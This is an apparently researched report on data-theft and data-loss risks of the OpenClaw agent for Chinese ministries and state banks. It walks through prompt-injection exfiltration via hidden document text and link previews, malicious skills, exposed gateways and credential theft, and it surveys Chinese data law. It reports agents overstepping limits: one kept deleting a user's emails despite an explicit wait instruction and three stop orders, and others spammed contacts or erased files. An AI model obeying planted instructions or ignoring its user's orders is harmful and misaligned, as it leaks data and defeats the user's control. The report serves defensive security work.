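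The table shows the stages the document passes through in the system. The safeguards listed for the reading stages come mainly from *Prompt injection*, a page in OpenClaw's current documentation.

| Stage | What happens | Safeguard that could stop the leak here | How the safeguard may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The document reaches the mailbox. | The office keeps outside mail away from the agent. | Staff want the agent mainly for reading mail. |
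| Opening | OpenClaw extracts the text, including the hidden part. | A separate "reader agent" without tools writes the summary and passes only that to the main agent. | The summary may repeat the hidden order. |
| Reading | The model treats the hidden text as an order from the official. | Markers label the text as untrusted, and a resistant model ignores the order. | Neither works every time. |
| Collection | The model requests internal papers, and OpenClaw opens them. | Least privilege or a sandbox keeps the papers out of reach. | The mailbox may contain sensitive letters too. |
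| Reply | The model writes a summary and adds a link containing passages from the papers. | A filter or a person checks outgoing links and messages. | A hurried official approves the message. |
| Preview | The chat app requests the link, and the attacker's server records the passages. | The office switches previews off. | The official clicks the link. |

The official receives a usable summary with an odd link underneath and has little reason to suspect anything. Complete logs would let an investigator work out which documents the agent had opened, but they would not prevent the leak.

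Limiting the agent's access to files is the most dependable of these measures because it protects data even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. If the agent can read only the document the attacker emailed, it can't leak anything the attacker doesn't already have.

A firewall may offer limited protection because the request to the attacker's server can come from outside the office. PromptArmor recorded preview requests from programs such as Slackbot and Telegram's bot, which the chat companies run. In such cases, only a normal chat message passes through the office's own equipment. For the same reason, a sandbox that blocks web access but lets the agent answer its user does not fully stop data from leaving.

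An administrator also has to restrict what the reader agent can pass on, because agents in current versions of OpenClaw can message one another by default.

### How often models obey hidden instructions

OpenClaw's documentation cites a crowdsourced test from 2026 with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. A leak that the agent mentioned in its reply would not have counted, even though the attacker would still have had the data.

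Even a 0.5% success rate leaves a risk when an attacker can make each attempt by sending an email. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an attack that fails with one wording will often fail with a similar one, but the attacker can change the wording.

The same documentation reports success rates above 80% against leading defences when human attackers adapt their methods to the defence. For a ministry or large bank, this figure is probably a better guide than the contest rates, which are averages that include clumsy attempts, because such institutions have to expect patient and well-funded opponents.

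All four models in the contest figures are American. The documentation gives no rate for DeepSeek or other Chinese models, but it warns that smaller and older models are easier to manipulate. A state body that runs a small model on its own hardware keeps its documents away from an outside provider, but its agent may be more likely to follow instructions in a malicious document.

### Malicious skills

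A malicious skill gives the attacker a more direct way in, because the user installs it and any code in it runs with the agent's own access to files and commands. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they approve and what a skill does. It describes a demonstration in which a skill that supposedly made animated images could silently download ransomware.

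Criminals began exploiting ClawHub within weeks after OpenClaw became popular. The security company Koi Security disclosed the campaign, called ClawHavoc, on 1 February 2026. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, API keys for language models and SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to servers. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

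A scanner for harmful code can miss some of these skills. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that the harmful part can be plain language, which the model interprets as a command. For example, a sentence telling the agent to copy a settings file to a "backup" address contains no malicious code.

#### What the 26% figure measures

Liu and colleagues found that about 26% of some 31,000 skills had a vulnerability. They collected the skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and did not examine ClawHub. Many writers on OpenClaw repeat the 26% figure. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, attribute it to the technology company Cisco instead.

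Researchers gathered 42,447 skills and analysed 31,132 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. Their scanner used fixed rules to find suspicious code and a language model to assess the text, and it flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. Of the skills analysed, 12.8% had only low-severity problems, such as asking for more access than necessary, and 8.1% had problems that could reflect carelessness or an attack. Another 5.2% had high-severity patterns, such as deliberately unreadable code, which the researchers regard as strong signs of malicious intent.

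To check the scanner, the researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. About 87% of the skills it flagged had a problem, and it found about 83% of the skills that had one. The label "likely malicious" is less certain, because only 23 of the 87 highest-risk skills showed clear signs of malice when the team reviewed them by hand. The 26% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of poor security in an early market, but it is not the share of skills that are malicious, and it does not describe ClawHub.

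Holzbauer and colleagues give a reason to distrust high counts of suspicious skills. ClawHub's own scanners rated 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. The researchers examined 2,887 pairs of flagged skills and GitHub projects, drawn from several sources, and checked whether each skill's behaviour made sense in its project. For example, reading passwords is alarming in isolation but normal in a password manager. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

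That low figure is limited because the study's method has to compare a skill with the GitHub project around it. ClawHub hosts uploaded skills itself, so a criminal can publish a skill there without a GitHub project. The study also found seven abandoned GitHub projects that an outsider could take over, affecting 121 skills on other marketplaces. A user could inspect one of those skills, find nothing wrong and later receive a harmful version.

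#### Counts of malicious skills

Counts of skills that researchers consider malicious, not just insecure, range from 76 to 1,184. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) includes only cases confirmed by hand and reports that there were more. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) scanned a much larger ClawHub collection, ran suspicious skills to see what they did, and reviewed the results. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven marketplaces, including ClawHub. The figures for Koi and the security company Bitdefender come from *ASTELD*, and the one for the Chinese security company Antiy comes from *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

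| Count | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | First audit of ClawHub |
| Bitdefender | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | Wider scan |
| Antiy, by 5 February 2026 | – | At least 1,184 | Skills traced to twelve accounts |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | Older copy of ClawHub | 76 | Confirmation by hand, incomplete |
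| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 627 | Scan, test runs and review by hand |
| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces | 400 | Review by hand of 620 flagged skills |

About 12% of the skills in Koi's audit were malicious, compared with just under 1% in the collection of 66,157. Much of this difference comes from a few publishers who uploaded a great many skills. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two accounts had published 88% of the malicious skills, and that many uploads can greatly raise the percentage in a small marketplace. The counts also differ because attackers republish skills under new names, and only some teams count every copy.

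ClawHub later removed most of the malicious skills these teams found. By 15 July 2026, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills in *From Instructions to Exploits* were still identifiable in its registry, and all 23 carried a warning label. In early March, though, an official had little reliable guidance for choosing among the marketplace's skills, which numbered 18,412 on 9 March, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

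*After the Party* (2026) reports that three automated scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 ClawHub skills, or 38%. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were previously undisclosed cases in three marketplaces, including ClawHub, that already used security checks. About 90% of the 400 involved data theft, which may be the most relevant finding in these studies for an employer concerned about data.

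### Exposed gateways and software flaws

Anyone who can send commands to the gateway can use the agent as its owner would. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, because the agent already accepts the attacker's messages as legitimate. An installation that accepts connections from the internet without a password therefore gives anyone who can reach it something close to remote control of the computer.

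#### Why the counts of exposed installations differ

The February count was more than 40,000, and the Chinese police centre's mid-March count was more than 200,000. In a paper from the same spring, Holzbauer and colleagues cite a count of 55,561 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

Rapid growth explains part of the difference between the February and March counts, but it cannot easily explain why two counts from about the same period differ almost fourfold. Differences in counting method probably matter more. People scanning for OpenClaw have to decide which signs identify it, which network ports to try, and whether an installation that was online last week still counts. One computer can also appear under several addresses. The police centre said its figure was for active installations but did not explain how it had counted them.

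The number of exposed gateways may overstate how many were vulnerable, since some required a password and others may have been decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. But internet scans miss every installation behind an office firewall, where most installations in ministries and banks would be.

#### CVE-2026-25253 and attacks through the browser

An attack can get past a firewall through the user's own browser. The best-known example is a software flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-25253. According to Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security*, a malicious link could start a connection that leaked the gateway's access token, which works like a password. With the token, an attacker could run any command on the machine.

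The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* states that researchers had demonstrated a full takeover within milliseconds of a victim opening a malicious link. The flaw affected all versions before 2026.1.29. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation, but it advised people who had visited untrusted sites with an older version to replace their tokens and other credentials.

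Wang and colleagues report a similar finding by the company Oasis Security. A malicious web page could hijack an agent on the same computer without a browser plug-in, and the user only had to visit the page. Holzbauer and colleagues describe what appears to be the same flaw under the name ClawJacked and note that OpenClaw's developers have fixed it.

The fix for CVE-2026-25253 was available about six weeks before the notices became public, so up-to-date installations were safe from this flaw in March. But an employer that did not know who had installed OpenClaw could not know which versions were running.

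#### How many flaws there were

OpenClaw's developers received 1,309 security reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that they published 535 as security advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical.

Steinberger argues that the raw total makes the program look worse than it is, because OpenClaw's fame led many people to search for flaws and some reports objected only that an agent could run commands, which it is designed to do. He has a point, though the developers were judging reports about their own work. The 535 published advisories still amount to almost five a day. Some were minor, but others described ways to get past protections that an office would rely on, namely identity checks, the sandbox and the approval process.

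### Credentials on the disk

An agent that reads mail and posts messages needs credentials for those services. Many of these credentials are tokens, which let a program use an account without asking for the password each time. An attacker who copies a token may be able to use the account from another computer, without further access to OpenClaw.

HackingPassion, a personal blog, reported in February 2026 that the program stored API keys and tokens for Gmail, Telegram and Slack as unencrypted text that any process on the machine could read. A blog is a weak source for a technical claim, but this claim is consistent with the warning from the Chinese police's security centre and with the behaviour of the malware. *ASTELD* describes a weather skill that stole API keys from a settings file in OpenClaw's folder, which the thieves could find because its location was the same on every installation.

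Malware that arrives another way can collect the same files. According to The Hacker News, criminals posted fake OpenClaw installers on GitHub that contained password-stealing programs. The security company Huntress found that one of these became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search results for people looking for OpenClaw on Windows. An employee could therefore have passwords stolen while trying to install the agent.

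Services connected to the agent can also leak credentials. Palo Alto Networks cites a finding by the security company Wiz that a badly configured database at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had exposed 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. The fault was Moltbook's, but the leak shows that a user may have to trust companies that the employer has never assessed.

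### From one computer to an internal network

The NVDB had warned that a problem on one machine could spread through an internal network. A hijacked agent could help such a problem spread because it runs under a real employee's account on a computer that other machines recognise.

Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, stresses that OpenClaw acts with its user's delegated authority. A request from the agent looks to a document server like a request from the employee. An attacker who controls the agent can open any shared folder the employee can, use internal websites where the employee is logged in, and message colleagues from the employee's real account. Those colleagues, or their own agents, are more likely to trust a document sent from that account.

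An attacker can also reach other systems if the computer holds credentials for them. The ClawHavoc skills collected SSH keys, and an administrator's keys may give direct access to servers. The fake installers described by The Hacker News also delivered GhostSocks, which turns an infected computer into a relay for someone else's traffic. An attacker could then reach internal systems through that computer, even after the user had deleted OpenClaw.

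Deng and colleagues call this movement from system to system an amplifier of the original attack. How far an attacker can move depends on the employee's access rights and on the barriers between parts of the network. A clerk's computer with access to one folder exposes much less than an administrator's, and an attacker cannot use this route to reach a system with no connection to the office network. But when an employee installs the agent without telling anyone, the people who know where those barriers are don't get to decide whether to accept the risk.

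### Are patches, isolation and least privilege enough?

OpenClaw's developers answer these concerns with advice much like CNCERT's and the NVDB's, telling users to update the program, isolate it and limit its access. On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger adds that companies should give separate agents and credentials to groups that do not fully trust one another.

Steinberger also objects to the best-known critical study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had switched off protections and given the agents broad access without a sandbox, and he considers it misleading to present the results as normal behaviour. His objection is fair for a well-managed installation, but less convincing for an office where employees set up the agent themselves, since some will also choose broad access and leave the sandbox off.

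Patches fix known flaws only if someone installs them. According to the project's announcement, OpenClaw had 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, or about one every two days. Few government IT departments could test updates at that pace. Patches also don't remove the basic weakness that allows prompt injection, because the model still receives instructions and documents as one text.

Running OpenClaw on a separate machine, with no work accounts and no route to the internal network, limits what an attacker can take to the data its user gives it. Each mailbox or folder the user connects exposes more data.

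**Least privilege** stops this form of theft if it completely removes one part of the trifecta. An agent that reads public web pages but has no access to internal data is reasonably safe. So is one that searches internal files but cannot read outside material or send anything out. Neither agent can handle an official's daily correspondence, which involves private files, letters from strangers and outgoing replies.

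Filters and resistant models can lower the risk in that mixed case, but Willison warns against relying on products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. Deng and colleagues similarly conclude from their tests that a defence at a single point may miss an attack that enters through a web page, is stored in memory and takes effect days later.

#### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

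OpenClaw 2.0 appeared on 31 August 2026, more than five months after the notices. Its release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, describe several changes that bear directly on data theft:

- Users can set a session to read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can grant full access.
- An approval now applies to the exact command that a person reviewed, so the agent cannot reuse it for a different one.
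- A new store can insert a protected password into an approved web request without showing it to the model.
- OpenClaw labels text from searches, web pages and plug-ins as untrusted before the model receives it.
- Security verdicts on a skill apply to one publisher and version, and skills that ClawHub takes from GitHub must come from a fixed copy of the code.

These changes would have made several of the attacks harder. The password store, for example, keeps a secret out of the text that a malicious document could get the model to repeat.

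The release notes list several remaining weaknesses. Commands still run directly on the computer unless the user enables sandboxing, as TechSpot also reported. Existing sessions keep their old permissions until someone changes them. The new store does not encrypt its contents on disk, so an attacker with access to the right folder can still read them. Hostile text can still influence the model despite the labels.

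SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) notes that users must still secure their own installations. Version 2.0 therefore gives a competent administrator better tools but does little for an employee who accepts the defaults on an office computer.

Patches, isolation and least privilege can be enough for a supervised agent with a narrow task and little sensitive data. Some risk of a leak remains if the agent reads outside mail and internal files and can also send messages. The installations that worried employers in March 2026 often had no supervision, so requiring approval first was a sensible way to find out whether any of the safeguards were in place.

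### Documented thefts

Criminals attacked OpenClaw users with real malware, in the ClawHavoc skills and in fake installers. Huntress found that the installer campaign was aimed broadly at people who wanted the program, not at one industry. The evidence for attacks through prompt injection, link previews and CVE-2026-25253 comes mainly from researchers who showed that they would work.

Neither the official warnings nor these technical studies name a Chinese state body that lost data to an attacker through OpenClaw. This is only weak evidence that no theft took place, because a ministry would have good reason to keep such a loss secret and might never notice it without full logs.

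## How data can be lost or disclosed without an attacker

OpenClaw can destroy or disclose data even when nobody is attacking it. Sometimes the agent makes a mistake, such as deleting files its user wanted to keep. At other times it does what the user asked, but the task involves sending a document to an outside company. Both can happen on a fully patched installation with no malicious skills.

### The inbox that OpenClaw started to empty

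On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started running deletion commands anyway. One command included a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes there.

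Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. This happens when the session fills the language model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

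That explanation fits how the program works, but it is Yue's own diagnosis, and she did not consider it complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and did not know whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones. The extent of the damage is uncertain too. Windows Central reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them.

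Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory to get approval before acting. Such a rule offers little protection. OpenClaw's developers state that memory can record an approval requirement but "does not enforce policy", and they refer users to approval settings and the sandbox for firm limits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly warns in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) that an agent can bypass or "forget" written instructions, so the system itself should block critical deletions and outgoing messages until a person approves them. Employers therefore cannot rely on staff wording their requests carefully.

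### Unwanted messages and missing documents

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw in late January to email himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, gives no technical cause. Boyd called the software "half-baked" and dangerous. Steinberger replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks, a description that would exclude many office workers.

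Bloomberg's later report on the Chinese notices, reprinted by ThePrint, mentions this case as background but does not suggest that Chinese officials had it in mind when they wrote the notices.

A consultant in Shanghai, surnamed Luo, told The Wire China that he had asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw through WeChat, to sort the files on his work computer into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports for his clients. The article leaves unclear whether QClaw, OpenClaw or the language model was at fault. It was published after the notices, so it cannot have prompted them, but the incident closely matches CNCERT's warning about mistaken operation.

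The Wire China also mentions users whose agents gave strangers personal information and company financial data. Without more detail, it is unclear whether these disclosures were mistakes or the result of attacks.

An agent is more likely to lose data by mistake when a request is vague. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that takes an order to "organize" old emails as permission to delete those it considers expired. The paper also cites a safety audit of OpenClaw, which found an overall safety rate of 58.9% and a rate of zero when the user's intention was ambiguous. The zero may come from a small number of tests, so it does not mean that every vague request ends badly. But people often give vague orders, and a human assistant would usually ask before deleting anything.

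### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three properties of data that an organisation needs to protect. **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can see the data. **Integrity** means that the data stay accurate and complete. **Availability** means that authorised people can use the data when they need to.

Luo mainly suffered a loss of availability, because he could no longer open his reports. Deletion can also damage integrity if a colleague later relies on the remaining files without realising some are missing. Boyd's agent sent messages in his name that he had not written, which is a problem of integrity. The messages would also have breached confidentiality if they had contained private information, but The Star does not report that they did.

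An agent updating a ministry's budget table might, by mistake, delete the file, enter a wrong figure or send the draft to the wrong mailing list. The disclosure is the hardest of these errors to undo, but the wrong figure may be the hardest to notice because the file still opens and looks normal.

### A 40-page memo and its copies

Confidentiality is also at risk when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose an official asks OpenClaw to summarise a 40-page internal memo and email the summary to a deputy. Assuming 3,000 characters a page, the memo has 120,000 characters. The examples in OpenClaw's *Context* work out at about four characters per token, the unit in which a model processes text, so the memo comes to about 30,000 tokens. A memo in Chinese would have different numbers of characters per page and per token.

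After sending the summary, the official asks one follow-up question about the memo. The whole exchange requires at least four requests to the model:

| Request | What OpenClaw sends | Memo text included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions and the official's order | None |
| 2 | The same text plus the memo, which the model has asked to open | 30,000 tokens |
| 3 | The conversation so far plus confirmation that the email has gone out | 30,000 tokens |
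| 4 | The conversation so far plus the follow-up question | 30,000 tokens |

The model provider has now received 90,000 tokens of memo text, which is the whole memo three times. This assumes that OpenClaw reads the memo all at once and keeps it in the conversation. If the program drops old file contents to save space, or compacts the session, later requests contain less of the memo.

If a model provider returns an error while processing a memo, OpenClaw can switch to a fallback model. If a different company runs that model, a second company receives the memo. Sending the same text to the original provider again reveals nothing new.

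An official using OpenClaw sees only a summary and an answer. IMDA warns that users may not realise their files and emails are going to an outside model provider, because OpenClaw sends them automatically. This is an easy mistake to make with a program that runs on the user's own computer.

#### What stays behind

Copies of data also build up outside the model provider's servers. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, session transcripts on the computer can include file contents and command output. The program may remove a file's contents from what it sends to the model, but the full history remains on disk. If the agent works in a sandbox, copies of the files it reads can build up there too.

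Current versions of OpenClaw automatically remove sensitive details from logs and transcripts, and users can add patterns for items such as access tokens and internal web addresses. Pattern matching is unlikely to recognise a confidential paragraph written in ordinary language.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.17 gave transcript files overly broad permissions, which let other users of the same computer read them. The fix came before the March notices but protected only users who had updated.

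Current versions of OpenClaw prompt the model to save important points to memory files before compaction. A fact saved from the memo could then be sent to a model provider weeks later during an unrelated task, possibly after the official has switched to a different provider.

When an official asks the agent in a chat app to summarize a memo, the chat service that delivers the reply also receives the summary, and a copy may remain on the official's phone. In a group chat, every member gets a copy. The summary may contain the memo's most sensitive points.

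An investigator might struggle to reconstruct what happened because, as IMDA notes, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. The transcripts can survive, so a computer may keep the confidential text but lose part of the technical record of what the agent did with it.

### Who receives the memo in four set-ups

The user's choice of model largely determines which outside companies receive the full memo. *Agents Unleashed* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as one of two defaults in early 2026, though users could choose a Chinese model instead.

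#### A foreign model used directly

With a direct account, the memo goes to the foreign provider. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic, one such provider, normally deletes text sent through its API (the connection that programs such as OpenClaw use) within 30 days. It can keep the text longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Customers can also agree to different terms, including zero retention.

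Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the default differently, saying that the company does not retain conversation content except for certain advanced models. Because the descriptions conflict, a cautious customer should plan for 30 days of retention. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for those advanced models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. The company promises not to train models on retained data without permission. These terms limit how long the memo stays on Anthropic's servers, but they cannot undo the disclosure.

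Anthropic does not allow Chinese state bodies to be customers, because its *Commercial terms* permit use only in supported countries and regions, which do not include China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that Chinese firms were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries abroad. It therefore extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This would bar a Chinese state bank's majority-owned subsidiary in Singapore. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

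#### A foreign model reached through a relay

A relay is a service that accepts a user's requests and forwards them to a model provider, often under its own account. OpenClaw works with any relay that has a compatible interface. An employee in China could use one to reach a model that is not directly available there, but the provider's regional restrictions would still apply.

The relay operator and the foreign provider both receive the memo. The operator can normally read the text, because the encrypted connection from the employee's computer ends at the relay. It can also keep a copy, even if the provider promises deletion. The agency has no contract with the provider and may not know who runs the relay. Of the four set-ups, this one gives the employer the least control.

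#### A Chinese cloud model

Models from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot are available in China without a relay, so a memo sent to one may never leave the country. It still leaves the agency, and the provider's terms determine how long the text stays on its servers.

The cloud company may hold much more than the memo. Asia Times reported that at the Shenzhen event in March, Tencent's engineers helped users open accounts on its cloud servers, install OpenClaw there, and connect models and chat tools. This setup also puts the transcripts, memory files and stored credentials on a rented server.

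Using a Chinese model does not guarantee that the data stay in China. According to OpenClaw's *Local models*, versions of the Chinese models MiniMax, Kimi and GLM are also available on servers in the United States. An agency would need to check where the server is and who runs it, as well as who developed the model.

#### A model on the agency's own machines

If the agency runs the model itself, it doesn't need to send the memo to a model provider. The agency's own administrators can probably still read it, but the agency chooses them and decides how long to keep the records.

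| Set-up | Who receives the full memo | Who decides how long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign model, used directly | The foreign provider | The provider, under its terms and the law |
| Foreign model through a relay | The relay operator and the foreign provider | Each company separately |
| Chinese cloud model | The Chinese provider, and the server host if that is another company | The companies, under their terms and the law |
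| Model on the agency's machines | No outside model provider | The agency |

The table covers only the text sent to the model. Whether a transfer is lawful depends on the memo's contents and the rules that apply to the agency, which later sections examine.

### Does a locally run model solve the problem?

OpenClaw's developers call a purely local model "the strongest privacy path", and it does avoid sending text to a model provider. But few employees acting alone could have set one up in March 2026. As late as May, an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Local models* put the cost of hardware for comfortable use at about $30,000 or more, which a ministry could afford but most of its staff could not. An employer that found an unapproved installation on an office computer therefore had good reason to suspect that some internal text had already gone to an outside company.

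Some set-ups that appear local still use outside models. The developers recommend keeping hosted models available as fallbacks, and a user can set one to take over when the local model fails. Another option keeps short requests on the local machine and sends only oversized ones to a hosted model, so a 40-page memo could leave the organisation.

Memory search can also disclose data. To find notes by meaning, OpenClaw converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and current versions use OpenAI's service for this by default. If the user has connected that service, text from the agent's notes can go to OpenAI even if a local model writes every answer. A user who knows the setting exists can choose a local alternative.

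Even with every model running locally, the agent's other connections can disclose parts of the memo:

- A chat app sends the summary through its own company's servers.
- A skill for translation or file conversion may upload the entire document to an outside service.
- A web search may include a project name or a figure from the memo in the query.

NVIDIA, whose OpenClaw guide covers local models, lists data exposure first among the main risks. An agency can reduce it by using an internal chat system, approving each skill and, as IMDA recommends, routing all outgoing connections through a checkpoint that permits only approved services. If the agency blocks all outside connections, a local model can keep the memo inside, but the agent can no longer search the web or write to outsiders.

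Running the model in-house does not stop the agent from deleting or altering files. It may make such errors more likely, because local models often have smaller context windows. The ones OpenClaw now sets up automatically have a window of about 64,000 tokens. Two 40-page memos and the standing instructions would overflow it and trigger compaction, the process Yue blamed for the loss of her instruction. An agency that uses a local model to protect confidentiality still needs backups and enforced approval for deletions.

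## What kinds of government and state-firm data Chinese law protects

Whether an employee may give a memo to an AI agent depends first on what the memo contains. Chinese law divides information into several categories, and a single office folder may contain files from all of them. The examples in the table are illustrative and aren't taken from official lists.

| Category | Main legal basis | In force since | Example |
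|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | Law on Guarding State Secrets, Articles 2, 13 and 14 | 1 May 2024 (current revision) | An unpublished negotiating position for talks with another government |
| Work secret | Law on Guarding State Secrets, Article 64 | 1 May 2024 | A ministry's candid assessment of a local office |
| Core data | Data Security Law, Article 21 | 1 September 2021 | Detailed operating data from a national payment system |
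| Important data | Data Security Law, Article 21, and the Network Data Security Regulation | 1 September 2021 and 1 January 2025 | Precise load data for a regional power grid |
| Government data | Data Security Law, Articles 37 to 43, and the Regulations on Government Data Sharing | 1 September 2021 and 1 August 2025 | A city's company registration records |
| Personal information | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 4 | 1 November 2021 | A bank customer's name and phone number |

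### State secrets

The Law on Guarding State Secrets defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that an authority has designated through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The fields it covers include major state decisions, defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and criminal investigation. Secrets of political parties can also qualify. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the 2024 revision kept this broad definition.

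The law has three levels of secrecy, which depend on the harm a leak would do. English translations of the two lower names vary.

- **Top secret (绝密):** a leak would cause especially serious harm. The secrecy period normally lasts up to 30 years.
- **Secret (机密):** a leak would cause serious harm. The limit is normally 20 years.
- **Confidential (秘密):** a leak would cause harm. The limit is normally 10 years.

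The national secrecy administration, alone or with other central bodies, lists the matters that can be classified in each field. Under the law's implementing regulations, in force since 1 September 2024, the employee handling a document must propose its classification level, secrecy period and permitted readers when it is created. A classification officer, who is either the head of the organisation or someone the head has appointed, then approves or rejects the proposal. Under the secrecy administration's rules on designating secrets, in force since 1 May 2025, the officer may not choose a level higher or lower than the one on the list.

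Central and provincial bodies can assign all three levels, and city-level bodies can assign the lower two. A county office can assign none unless a higher body delegates the power. Without that power, an office that produces a document that belongs on the list must protect it at once and refer the decision to a higher body.

Anyone who summarises, combines or elaborates on classified material must give the new text a classification derived from the original, even if their office has no authority to classify information itself. A summary that OpenClaw wrote of a secret report would probably be a state secret too, but the agent would not mark it as one, and the employee might treat it as an ordinary chat message.

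Classified documents carry a mark consisting of the classification level, a star and the secrecy period. The law forbids putting this mark on anything that is not a state secret.

### Work secrets

Article 64 of the secrecy law covers matters that state bodies and other units handling state secrets produce or obtain in their work, if those matters are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. A state bank therefore falls under the article only if it handles state secrets. The article leaves the detailed rules to separate measures.

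Central state bodies define which matters count as work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration. Their staff then apply the lists. The 2025 rules prohibit anyone from designating a work secret as a state secret, which stops a cautious office from stamping every internal paper "confidential". The category concerns government staff far more than foreign companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*

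Work secrets may be the hardest category to manage for an employer worried about OpenClaw. They often appear in ordinary correspondence, they lack the standard mark that identifies state secrets, and the threshold for harm, "certain adverse effects", is low and vague.

### Core data and important data

The Data Security Law grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak, alteration or misuse could cause. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), Article 21 defines core data as data concerning national security, the foundations of the economy, essential public welfare or other major public interests. Core data is the most sensitive part of important data, but the article does not define important data.

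The Network Data Security Regulation introduced a definition of important data. Fangda Partners' *Chinas New Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) summarises it as data that could directly harm national security, economic operations, social stability, or public health and safety if someone leaked, destroyed, altered or illegally used it. A leak that only embarrasses a bank or costs it money would not meet this test, because the harm must be to the country or the public.

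Regulators and data holders share the job of identifying important data. A national coordination body oversees the work, and regions and ministries draw up catalogues for their own areas and industries. According to Sabio's English text of the *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, organisations must identify and declare their important data, and once the authorities confirm it, they notify the organisation or publish the result. Jamestown Foundation's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms* describes the same two-way process and gives the example of the car industry, for which the Cyberspace Administration and four ministries set out six general categories of important data.

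The catalogues Fangda Partners found in national standards and free-trade zones still lacked detailed guidance on how to apply them, so an employee at a state bank would need to know what the bank had declared as well as what the law says.

### Government data

Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) defines government data as data that government departments collect or generate while performing their lawful duties, excluding state secrets and work secrets. The definition comes from the Regulations on Government Data Sharing, which are meant to let departments use one another's records instead of collecting them again.

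The exclusion does not make the remaining data public. Company records may contain personal information, and one department may share data with another without allowing outsiders to see it. MLex's *China enacts regulations to boost government data sharing, effective Aug. 1* (2025) reports that departments must assess confidentiality when they catalogue their data.

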